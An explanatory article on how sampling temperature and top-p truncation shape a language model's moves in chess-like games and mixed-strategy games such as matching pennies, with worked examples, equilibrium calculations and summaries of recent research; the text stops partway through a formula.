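# Sampling temperature and top-p in language models that play strategic games

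## How a model's probabilities become a move

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible continuation is. Software then uses these probabilities to choose a continuation, and its temperature and top-p settings govern how closely it keeps to the most probable one. When the text names a chess move, a bid or a choice between two boxes, these settings also affect how predictable the player is. Randomness can hurt the player in a game with one best move on each turn, but it can help against an opponent who learns the player's habits.

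### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, put its usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

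pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. The software picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the longer text.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a player has four legal moves, A to D, each a single token, with scores of about 2.48, 1.61, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 12, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 20, so at T = 1 the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the exponentials, giving about 144, 25, 4 and 1, and raising it to 2 takes their square roots.

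| Move | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The order of the moves is the same in every column. Temperature changes how often the model departs from A, but it cannot make B more likely than A. If B is the better move, lowering the temperature makes play worse. Aboulalaâ stresses that a model outputs a probability distribution, not a "best" token, and that choosing a token is a separate decision problem with its own measure of loss. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the model's training text. Whether a typical move is also strong depends on that text and on the game.

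As T approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs generally treat a setting of zero as greedy decoding. A hosted model's output may still vary a little at that setting, for reasons outside the sampling step.

At any higher temperature, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the move whose range contains it. At T = 1, numbers below 0.60 select A, those from 0.60 to 0.85 select B, and higher numbers select the remaining moves. A draw of 0.72 therefore selects B. The same draw selects A at T = 0.5, where A's range extends to 0.83, and C at T = 2, where B's range ends at 0.70.

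### Cutting off the tail

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove any moves, so D keeps some positive probability until the software switches to greedy decoding. Truncation removes moves by setting the probabilities of some tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1; with k = 2 at T = 1, the model plays A with probability 0.71 and B with 0.29. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, so the number of tokens kept changes from step to step.

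With p = 0.9, the software keeps the most probable moves until their total probability reaches at least 0.9. At T = 1, moves A and B total 0.85 and C brings the total to 0.95, so the software drops D and rescales the other three to 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. At T = 2, the first three moves total only 0.88, so the software keeps D as well. At T = 0.5, A and B already total 0.97, so it drops both C and D.

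These figures assume that temperature is applied first, which is the usual order. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, describes a sampler that applies temperature, then top-k, then top-p. Aboulalaâ gives the same sequence but notes that it is only a convention. A program that truncated first would drop D based on the T = 1 probabilities and then flatten the rest, which at T = 2 leaves A with 0.49, B with 0.31 and C with 0.20. The final distribution therefore depends on the order of these steps as well as on the temperature and top-p values.

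The effect of a top-p value also depends on the temperature. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that slip into the wrong language, gives an example with five candidate tokens and p = 0.75. One candidate survives at T = 0.3, three at T = 0.5 and four at T = 1. *DoubtLess* reports that the recommended settings for the reasoning mode of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, are a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Applied to the four moves, these settings remove the fourth and leave A at 0.78, B at 0.18 and C at 0.04. C stays only because A and B together fall just short of 0.95 before the fourth move is removed.

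*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as a way to get readable prose from GPT-2. Searching for a highly probable continuation produced loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. The researchers attributed the gibberish to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together probable enough that sampling occasionally picks one. The risk grows with length. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage is almost certain to include a token from it, and the model then builds on that token. A move that takes a single token runs the 3 percent risk only once.

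Holtzman and colleagues judged top-p by human ratings and by how closely its output resembled human writing in likelihood, diversity and repetition. They proposed it for open-ended text, such as stories, where many continuations are acceptable. They distinguished this from directed tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output and searching for a probable output does less harm. They did not test top-p for choosing actions for a payoff, and by their distinction a position with one good move looks more like translation than like story writing.

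The theory behind truncation has the same limit. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a non-zero true probability, meaning that it could occur at that point in the kind of text the model imitates. In a game, this guarantees only that somebody might play the move. A popular blunder meets that condition, and top-p may discard a strong move that few people find.

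### Why token randomness is not move randomness

The four moves so far have been one token each. Real outputs are longer, and a program has to extract a move from them. Hydari and Iqbal write this step as a function, Parse, that maps a whole output to an action. An output is an invalid action if the program cannot read it or if it names a move the rules forbid. Play depends on the action distribution, which is the probability of each move once the software has sampled every token. A move's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that parse to it. Temperature and top-p act on tokens, so their effect on the action distribution depends on which token sequences parse to each move.

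Suppose that each move takes two tokens, and that A begins with one token while B, C and D all begin with another, as chess moves by the same piece can. At T = 1 the move probabilities stay the same. The first token splits 0.60 to 0.40, and the second divides the 0.40 among B, C and D in the same proportions as before. At T = 0.5 the software sharpens each token's distribution separately. The first token splits 0.69 to 0.31, because the probabilities of B, C and D are combined at that step, and the second token gives B most of the 0.31. The model ends up playing A with probability 0.69, B with 0.26, C with 0.04 and D with 0.01. With one-token moves, the same temperature gave A 0.83 and B 0.14, so the change in notation alone nearly doubles how often the model plays B.

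Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove in general that a low temperature does not sharpen the distribution over whole strings. In their counterexample, one string beginning with the token *a* has probability 0.40, and two strings beginning with *b* have 0.25 each (the printed figures sum to 0.90, which does not affect the comparison). Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it chooses *b*, with a total of 0.50, and finishes with a string of probability 0.25. It can miss the most probable move in a game in the same way. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that this happens because temperature compares next tokens without information about the answers they lead to. In its two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 leaves 0.308 of the probability on answers that begin with an uncertain token, compared with 0.213 when the sharpening works on complete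 answers.

The same move can also be written in several ways, such as "Nf3", "g1f3" or "knight to f3" in chess. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability of that meaning. Suppose, for simplicity, that each spelling is one token and that the model divides A's 0.60 evenly among three spellings. Each then has probability 0.20, so greedy decoding always plays B, which has 0.25. At T = 0.5 the model still plays A with probability 0.62, but this probability approaches zero as the temperature does. A low enough temperature therefore steers the model away from the move it originally gave the most probability.

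How often that happens depends on how much probability goes to other spellings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this probability cannot change which answer ranks first if it is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. For example, if A's standard spelling held 0.50, its variants held 0.10 and the gap to B was 0.25, A would still rank first because 0.10 is less than 0.25. A prompt that makes the model use one notation should prevent most of the problem.

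Reasoning complicates this because many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and that text has usually determined the move by the time the model reaches the answer token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) traced this effect in GPT-3.5, by now an old model. For each token in a complete response, the researchers swapped in each probable alternative and generated the rest many times. The paper argues that the last tokens of a response are nearly deterministic given the preceding text, but an earlier token could change the outcome. On one question, the leading answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token, after which nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. Some of these "forking tokens" were punctuation marks or spaces. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025)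 found a similar pattern in models that grade text. The spread of the final grade was narrower when the model reasoned first, which the paper attributes to the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty.

In symbols, if r stands for a reasoning trace and a for a move, then

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(a | r)

and a setting that touches only the answer token changes only the last factor. Let 60 percent of the model's traces argue for A, 25 percent for B, 10 percent for C and 5 percent for D. After any trace, let the answer token give 0.97 to the move the trace argued for and 0.01 to each of the others. The model then plays A about 59 percent of the time. Greedy decoding on the answer token alone raises that to 60 percent, and B, C and D remain at 25, 10 and 5. Without the reasoning, the same change would have taken A from 60 percent to 100.

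Making a model's moves less varied would require lowering the temperature of its reasoning too, but the effect is hard to predict because much of the randomness in a reasoning trace is in the wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that methods that use high entropy (probability spread widely over the next token) to find forks in the reasoning also flag places where the candidates are "company" and "company's". Some high-entropy tokens do affect the direction of the argument, however. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) set a separate temperature for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and found that they benefit from a higher temperature than the rest. A single temperature for the whole output is therefore a compromise between what suits these tokens and what suits the others.

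Sampled reasoning does not necessarily yield varied moves. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) drew three responses to each of 60 questions at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. On the reasoning test ProsQA, the small reasoning model DS-R1-7B gave the same answer all three times on 93 percent of the questions. It was also right about 97 percent of the time, so it may have agreed with itself partly because the questions were easy for it.

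*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) compares the same weights with reasoning off and on at T = 1. Each prompt asks the model to choose between two letters with stated, unequal probabilities. The open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 answers after reasoning. The choice barely varied after reasoning, even though the model had sampled many tokens to reach it. Because the temperature setting doesn't reveal this, the practical way to learn a reasoning model's action distribution is to pose the same decision many times and count the choices.

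### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Whether a given action distribution is a good one depends on the game. A payoff is what a player receives for a particular combination of choices, in money, points or a win. Foster's experiments use a form of matching pennies, in which two players choose at the same time, Row hoping to match and Column hoping to mismatch. In one version the prizes in dollars, Row's first, are these:

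| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 20, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

A player's best response is the choice that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. If Row always plays Top, Column's best response is Right, which pays $20 every time. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The prizes above add up to $30 in every cell, so subtracting $15 from each prize makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

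If either player always makes the same choice, the opponent can exploit it. A mixed strategy instead picks each move at random with set probabilities. If Row plays Top with probability q, Column expects to earn 20 − 10q dollars from Left and 10 + 10q from Right. These are equal when q is one half, and Column then expects $15 from either move. If Row plays Top 60 percent of the time, Column can expect $16 by playing Right. The same reasoning gives Column an equal mix of Left and Right. The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

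This table calls for equal probabilities, but most games don't. If Row's prize in the top-left cell rises from $20 to $40, the game is no longer zero-sum. Row's equilibrium mix stays at one half, because it has to keep Column indifferent and Column's prizes have not changed. Column must now play Left only a quarter of the time to keep Row indifferent. Each player's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on the opponent's payoffs. Temperature only sharpens the model's existing probabilities or flattens them towards equality, and the softmax formula has no term that adjusts them towards the required quarter.

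Decision quality is how well the chosen moves serve the player's payoff, which is separate from how much the moves vary between runs. A model can play the same losing move in every game, and a player who mixes evenly in the table above leaves Column nothing to exploit even though its moves vary as much as possible. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment in which players did well by making the same choice as a partner in one arm and a different choice in the other. The researchers repeated both arms at the lowest and highest temperatures that each model allows. The highest temperatures made copies of a model agree less often, which helped them when they had to differ and hurt them when they had to match. Even at those extremes, human subjects did better than the models at differing and worse at matching.

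## What theory predicts about sampling and the quality of play

Sampling affects the quality of play differently in chess, where every position has at least one best move, than in matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern. We can predict much of this difference with simple algebra.

### When one move is best

Give each move i a value vᵢ, such as the chance of winning after playing it, and suppose again that every move is a single token. Write β for 1/T, so that lowering the temperature means raising β. The expected value of the model's choice is

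V(β) = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

Differentiating the softmax formula for pᵢ gives dpᵢ/dβ = pᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), where zᵢ is the score of move i and z̄ is the average score under the current probabilities. Moves that score above this average gain probability as the sampler cools, and the rest lose it. Multiplying by the values and adding up gives

dV/dβ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) = Cov(v, z)

The expected value of play changes with β = 1/T at a rate equal to the covariance between a move's value and its log-probability at T = 1. Log-probability can replace the move's score here because the two differ only by a constant, which does not affect the covariance. Lowering the temperature therefore improves play only if the model tends to give better moves more probability, and makes play worse if it tends to give them less.

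This example uses the four moves A to D from the previous section, which have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 at T = 1. It assumes that A wins 60 percent of the time, B 55 percent, C 50 percent and D, a blunder, 10 percent. The last column of the table changes only D's win rate, to 90 percent. D is then a brilliant move, but the model still assigns it a low probability.

| Setting | Expected win chance, D a blunder | Expected win chance, D brilliant |
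|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.592 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| T = 1 | 0.553 | 0.593 |
| T = 2 | 0.507 | 0.606 |

When D is a blunder, the model ranks the moves correctly, and every reduction in temperature raises the chance of winning. At T = 1 the covariance is about 0.066, so raising β from 1 to 1.1 adds roughly 0.007 to that chance. Sampling at T = 1 lowers the chance of winning by 0.0475 compared with greedy play. D accounts for more than half of that loss, although the model plays it only one time in twenty. B and C are nearly as good as A, so playing them lowers the chance only slightly. Top-p of 0.9 removes D and recovers half of the loss.

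When D is brilliant, the covariance at T = 1 is slightly negative, and a temperature of 2 gives better results than greedy play. The gain is small because raising the temperature makes unlikely moves more probable whether or not they are good. Even choosing among the four moves at random would win only 64 percent of the time, against 90 percent for a player who recognised D. Top-p makes play worse here because it removes D, the best move.

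The covariance uses the current probabilities as weights, so its sign can change as the temperature falls. Suppose D is a blunder again, but the model prefers A, which wins 55 percent of the time, to B, which wins 60 percent. Cooling from T = 1 helps at first because it removes probability from D, and the expected win chance rises from 53.5 percent to about 55.4 percent near T = 0.45. Further cooling mostly takes probability from B, and the win chance falls to 55 percent under greedy play. A moderate temperature can therefore be best even in a game with one best move, though its advantage over greedy play in this example is less than half a percentage point.

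### Errors over a whole game

The sampler has many chances to pick a blunder during a game. Suppose that D, or a move like it, has the same probability p of being sampled on each of 40 turns, and that playing it once loses the game. The chance of never playing it is (1 − p)⁴⁰.

| Setting | Chance of D on one turn | Chance of avoiding D for 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.6% | 79% |
| T = 1 | 5% | 13% |
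| T = 2 | 12.3% | 0.5% |

Raising T from 0.5 to 1 lowers the expected win chance on a single turn only from 0.588 to 0.553, but it lowers the chance of a clean game from about four in five to about one in eight. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 removes D on every turn and raises the chance of a clean game to 100 percent. At T = 2, the same top-p keeps D, as the previous section showed, and has no effect.

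Forty turns is a realistic length for a chess game. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Transcendence* that games played by a chess model they trained averaged 38.2 moves. The calculation otherwise overstates the risk in most real games, because few positions offer a losing move that the model has an appreciable chance of playing. If only five of the 40 turns do, the chance of a game without a losing move rises to 77 percent at T = 1 and 52 percent at T = 2.

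The calculation also assumes that turns are independent. In practice, a model may misread some games from the start and play others soundly. If errors cluster this way at the same average rate, more games are free of blunders. In the extreme case, where the model blunders on every turn in 5 percent of games and never in the rest, 95 percent of games are free of blunders instead of 13 percent.

Finally, the calculation assumes that players never recover from a blunder. In practice, a weak opponent may lose the advantage again, and many puzzles let a player undo a step. But an error can also make recovery harder, because the model then conditions on a record that contains bad play. Temperature should matter most in long games where many bad moves look plausible and players can't recover from them.

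### Low temperature as a vote

Nothing so far explains why a model's most probable moves should be good. Zhang and colleagues identify a condition under which they are.

Their model learns purely by imitating k players, whom they call experts even when the players are weak. For each position, one player picked at random supplies the move. With unlimited data, training makes the model's probabilities equal to the average of the players' probabilities:

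f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the position, y is a move and fᵢ is the strategy of player i. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when the model earns a higher average reward than the best player it imitates.

At T = 1 the model cannot beat the best player, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The model's reward is therefore the plain average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's reward. Lowering the temperature breaks this linearity by shifting probability onto the move with the highest average probability across the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best player at all temperatures below some threshold if and only if its greedy version does.

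Two weak players are enough to show the effect. In one position, the first plays the good move G 40 percent of the time and a mistake, L, 60 percent of the time. The second also plays G 40 percent of the time, but plays a different mistake, R, the rest of the time. Averaging their move probabilities gives 0.40 for G and 0.30 for each mistake. A model that samples from this average at T = 1 plays G 40 percent of the time, as each player does. At T = 0.5 it plays G 47 percent of the time, at T = 0.1 it does so about 90 percent of the time, and under greedy decoding it always does.

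Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the players. Each move played in the training games counts as a vote, and the move with the most votes wins even without a majority. In the example, G wins because the players all choose it some of the time, while their mistakes differ. If each player voted only for their favourite move, a mistake would win, because both favourites are mistakes.

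The paper proves the result for two idealised cases. In one, a single player picks the best move except on a fixed share of turns, when it chooses uniformly at random. The best move therefore remains the most frequent choice, and greedy decoding recovers perfect play. In the other, each player is perfect in one kind of position and plays uniformly at random everywhere else. In each kind of position, the other players' votes spread evenly over the moves, so the specialist's votes decide the move.

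These proofs use a different temperature formula from the one in a sampler. Zhang and colleagues apply the softmax to probabilities, whereas a sampler applies it to scores, and at a temperature of 1 their version doesn't return the original distribution. The conclusion still holds because the proof needs only the limit as temperature approaches 0, where both versions select the most probable move. But a user can't infer from it which numerical setting is low enough.

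The vote fails when players share the same errors. Suppose that players in the training games fall for a trap 60 percent of the time. A model that samples at T = 1 also falls for it 60 percent of the time, and a model that uses greedy decoding falls for it every time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require that errors be uncorrelated and observe that non-experts often share misconceptions.

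The researchers also tested the favourable case in a simulation. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about a fictional world, and each expert got a fixed share of the facts right and made independent errors on the rest. GPT-2, an early language model, was then fine-tuned on these paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model completed more than 80 percent of them correctly under greedy decoding. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The correct answer could be the most common one even when few experts knew it, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives. That assumption is optimistic for a game in which beginners all make the same few mistakes.

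A model can also outdo the players without lowering the temperature. The impossibility result at T = 1 assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption and show that a model can gain when people contribute more data on the subjects they know best. Suppose that two players are each right 90 percent of the time in their own kind of position and 50 percent in the other's, and that the two kinds are equally common, so each player is right 70 percent of the time overall. If the specialist supplies 80 percent of the moves in each kind of position, a model sampling at T = 1 is right 82 percent of the time.

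How far the theorem applies in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues point out that few chess positions after about move 15 have been seen before, so there is no literal vote over past moves, and the model has to treat similar positions alike. They still found the predicted effect in two of the three chess models they trained. They also excluded the further training that chatbots receive after imitation. If that training rewards winning, it may make good moves more probable for reasons unrelated to voting.

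A program can also ask the model for several complete answers and play the most frequent move. This vote acts on the whole action distribution, so it averages over different reasoning traces and different spellings of a move, which lowering the token temperature does not do. If a program draws three answers at T = 1 in the four-move example and breaks ties at random, the chance of A rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and the chance of the blunder falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

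Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, show why some randomness can improve such a vote. In their example, advisers decide whether to recommend buying a stock after seeing either a mildly bad signal or a very bad one. A perfectly rational adviser says "sell" in both cases, so polling them reveals nothing about which signal is more common. A noisy adviser recommends buying 27 percent of the time after the mild signal and under 1 percent of the time after the very bad one, so the number of "buy" votes carries information. A single noisy adviser earns 0.43 in their units, against 0.50 for a rational one, but a team of noisy advisers whose votes are combined optimally earns 0.51.

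They found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since retired, on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A temperature of zero was slightly better for single answers, and higher temperatures were better when the final answer was chosen by a vote among three or five samples. The advantage of greedy decoding in games with a best move therefore applies to a program that takes one sample per turn.

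### When the right play is a mixture

In matching pennies the ranking of the moves, which temperature preserves, is of no use. What matters is the odds between them, which temperature changes. If the model plays move i with probability pᵢ and move j with probability pⱼ at T = 1, then at temperature T the odds are

(pᵢ / pⱼ)^(1/T) to 1

Suppose a model playing Row gives Top nine times the probability of Bottom, perhaps only because "Top" comes first in the prompt. In equilibrium, Row plays the two with equal probability. With the dollar prizes from the previous section, a Column player who knows Row's probabilities can earn the amounts in the last column, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

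| Temperature | Odds of Top to Bottom | Share of Top | Column's best earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | always Top | 100% | $20.00 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | $19.88 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | $19.00 |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | $17.50 |
| 3.2 | about 2 to 1 | 67% | $16.65 |
| 10 | about 1.25 to 1 | 55% | $15.55 |

The excess over $15 is Row's exploitability, and raising the sampling temperature reduces it. But the odds reach 2 to 1 only at a temperature of about 3.2, and they approach 1 to 1 only as the temperature goes to infinity.

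A real sampler would often produce illegal output well before that, because it chooses among the whole vocabulary. Suppose the two legal moves hold 99.9 percent of the probability at T = 1, and 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. At T = 3.2, those tokens gain so much probability that fewer than one output in a hundred is a legal move. Top-p does not prevent this when it is applied after temperature, as it usually is, because the probabilities have already been flattened. Top-k with k = 2 does prevent it, but choosing that value requires knowing in advance that the position has exactly two legal moves and that each is a single token.

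Many games also need different mixtures at different points. For one temperature to produce equilibrium play everywhere, the equilibrium probabilities σ would have to satisfy

log(σᵢ / σⱼ) = (1/T) · log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

for every pair of moves that the equilibrium uses, at every decision point, with the same T. Nothing in a model's training makes that likely. Where the model gives odds of 9 to 1 and the equilibrium is 3 to 1, the right temperature is 2, and anything higher makes play too random. If the equilibrium favours the move that the model ranks second, no temperature works.

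*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) exactly solves a bluffing game that shows how varied the requirements can be. Two players each receive a secret number from 1 to 6 and claim a number at least that high. Each also sets a threshold from 1 to 7 and challenges any claim that reaches it. The higher claim earns 3 points. A challenger who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, while one who makes a false accusation gives 2 points to the other player.

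In the equilibrium they found, a player holding a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player holding a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a player holding 3 or more always tells the truth. Thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 have probability 3/16 each, and a threshold of 7, which means never challenging, has probability 7/16. With these bluffs, any claim of 3 or more is false with probability 1/3. If p is the chance that a claim is false, a challenge is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero at p = 1/3, so the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often. To play this equilibrium, a model would have to choose between two claims with equal probability when it holds a low number, always make the same claim when it holds a high one, and favor a threshold of 7 over each of the others by 7 to 3. A single temperature can produce all of these only if the model's probabilities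 already have nearly the right shape.

### Why predictable play loses

Greedy decoding loses the most against an opponent who can anticipate it. Theorists measure this loss over repeated play by regret, which is how much worse a player does than if it had always taken the single action that turned out best. A player is learning if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Linear regret, where the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, means the player keeps making the same kind of mistake.

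Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, use a standard example in which follow-the-leader, a sensible but deterministic rule, has linear regret. The rule picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. In the first round, action 1 loses 5 and action 2 loses nothing. After that, the two actions take turns losing 10, starting with action 2. Follow-the-leader picks the losing action in every round after the first, so it loses at least 990 over 100 rounds. Always choosing action 1 loses 495, and choosing by coin toss each round loses 497.5 on average.

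GPT-4 predicted the alternation and did well on this sequence. Park and colleagues then tried an opponent that sees the model's probabilities each round and assigns a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other. If the more probable action has probability p, the model loses 10p per round on average. The two actions' losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. Regret therefore grows by at least 10p − 5 per round, which is 5 for a greedy player, 4 for one that samples at odds of 9 to 1, and 2.5 at odds of 3 to 1. Sampling slows the growth of regret but doesn't stop it unless p is close to one half. Against this opponent, Park and colleagues could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models. The section on games that reward unpredictable play covers such measurements.

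A deterministic player can be hard to predict. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, but in a repeated game the prompt grows every round, so the moves may still vary in a complicated way. To predict them, an opponent has to learn the pattern or run the same model on the same prompt. Against an opponent who does neither, greedy play may have no disadvantage. If that opponent has habits of its own, the best reply may well be a single fixed move.

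### Quantal response and what λ measures

Economists use a formula with the same shape as the softmax to describe imperfect players. Under quantal response, a player chooses action i with probability

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i. Better actions are more likely but not certain. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium every player follows this rule against the others' actual choice probabilities.

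Some authors write 1/λ as a temperature. In *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025) call a human player who maximises payoff "cold" and one who chooses at random "hot". They estimated this temperature from people's offers in one money-sharing experiment and used it to predict offers in another. Their temperature describes how sharply a person responds to payoffs, whereas a sampler's temperature acts on a model's scores, which need not follow payoffs.

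Huang and colleagues link sampling temperature T to λ by assuming that a model's scores are proportional to expected payoffs, so that zᵢ = c·uᵢ for some constant c. Then λ = c/T, and halving the temperature doubles λ. The example of four moves in which D is a blunder shows how this assumption can fail. The scores of A, B and C fall by about 0.9 for every 0.05 drop in win chance, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 18. At that λ, the odds of A against D would be several thousand to 1. The model gives only 12 to 1, because its scores fall much less per unit of lost win chance for the blunder than they do among A, B and C.

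In matching pennies, Top and Bottom have the same expected payoff against an opponent who mixes evenly, so quantal response predicts equal probabilities at every λ. A model that plays Top nine times in ten against such an opponent must be responding to something other than payoffs, such as the order of the options. Lowering the temperature makes it play Top even more often, just as it would strengthen a preference for a better move.

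Huang and colleagues tested the link on GPT-4o-mini with a classic belief task. The model was shown a ball drawn from one of two boxes with different mixes of red and blue balls and had to identify which box it came from. They ran 400 versions of the problem 20 times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, then fitted a logistic curve relating how often the model chose the left box to the correct probability that the ball came from it. The fitted λ was effectively infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1.

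λ falls as the temperature rises, as predicted, but by less than predicted. If λ were c/T, its value at temperature 0.5 would be twice its value at 1, but it is only about 1.5 times as large. So the scores were probably not proportional to payoffs, even in a task with two options and a clear right answer. The researchers also added a mirror image of every observation, swapping left and right, which makes the fitted curve symmetric and hides any preference the model had for one box. The experiment supports the looser claim that raising the temperature makes choices respond less sharply to the odds.

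Because λ = c/T, choices depend only on the ratio, and a fitted λ cannot distinguish a model with strong preferences sampled at a high temperature from one with weak preferences sampled at a low temperature. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data at a temperature of 1 and warn that their λ values mix the models' preferences with the providers' decoding. Separating the two would require the models' token scores. The fitted λ also depends on the unit of payment, so stating the same prizes in cents instead of dollars divides it by 100.

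Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to measure the effect of temperature directly in the bluffing game. Claude Haiku 4.5 played ten games against itself at each of four temperatures, and they counted how often it bluffed with a 3 or lower. The rates were 57 percent at T = 0.3, 65 percent at 0.5, 50 percent at 0.7 and 55 percent at 1, each with a standard error of about 5 points. If the odds of bluffing were the same for every such number, then by the odds formula a rate of 55 percent at T = 1 would become about 67 percent at T = 0.3. But moving the T = 1 rate by one standard error either way shifts that prediction to between about 52 and 80 percent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say the test is too small to be conclusive.

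Their results give further reasons not to read λ as a measure of rationality. GPT-4o-mini bluffed least of the models with usable data and had the highest λ. A constant bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well as quantal response did. In an earlier version of the paper, Kimi K2, a reasoning model, had a λ of 1.10 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or betray the other. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the figure after finding that 78 percent of the model's answers were empty because it had used up its token limit. Their program had recorded each empty answer as a betrayal, so the λ mostly described the program's default move.

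Quantal response may still help explain where a model's randomness comes from. Park and colleagues suggest that people who write about their decisions choose in roughly this way, by adding random noise to their total past losses and picking the action that looks best. A model that imitates such people would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, a version of follow-the-leader that uses this noise to avoid linear regret. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, since only the companies know the training data. If it is right, sampling at T = 1 keeps the useful noise, while greedy decoding removes it and turns the player back into follow-the-leader.

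### Sampling a belief about the opponent

Randomness can also enter earlier, when a player forms a view of the opponent. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that language models act more like players who guess what the opponent is doing and respond to that guess than like maximisers of expected payoff. Kang proves that such players can still reach equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game.

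In posterior-sampling best response, the player keeps a list of strategies the opponent might be following and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, so strategies that predicted the observed moves become more probable. The player then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it, as if the opponent were certain to be following it.

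Acting on one guess is usually worse than weighing all the possibilities. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang shows that the loss, judged by the player's own beliefs, is at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²

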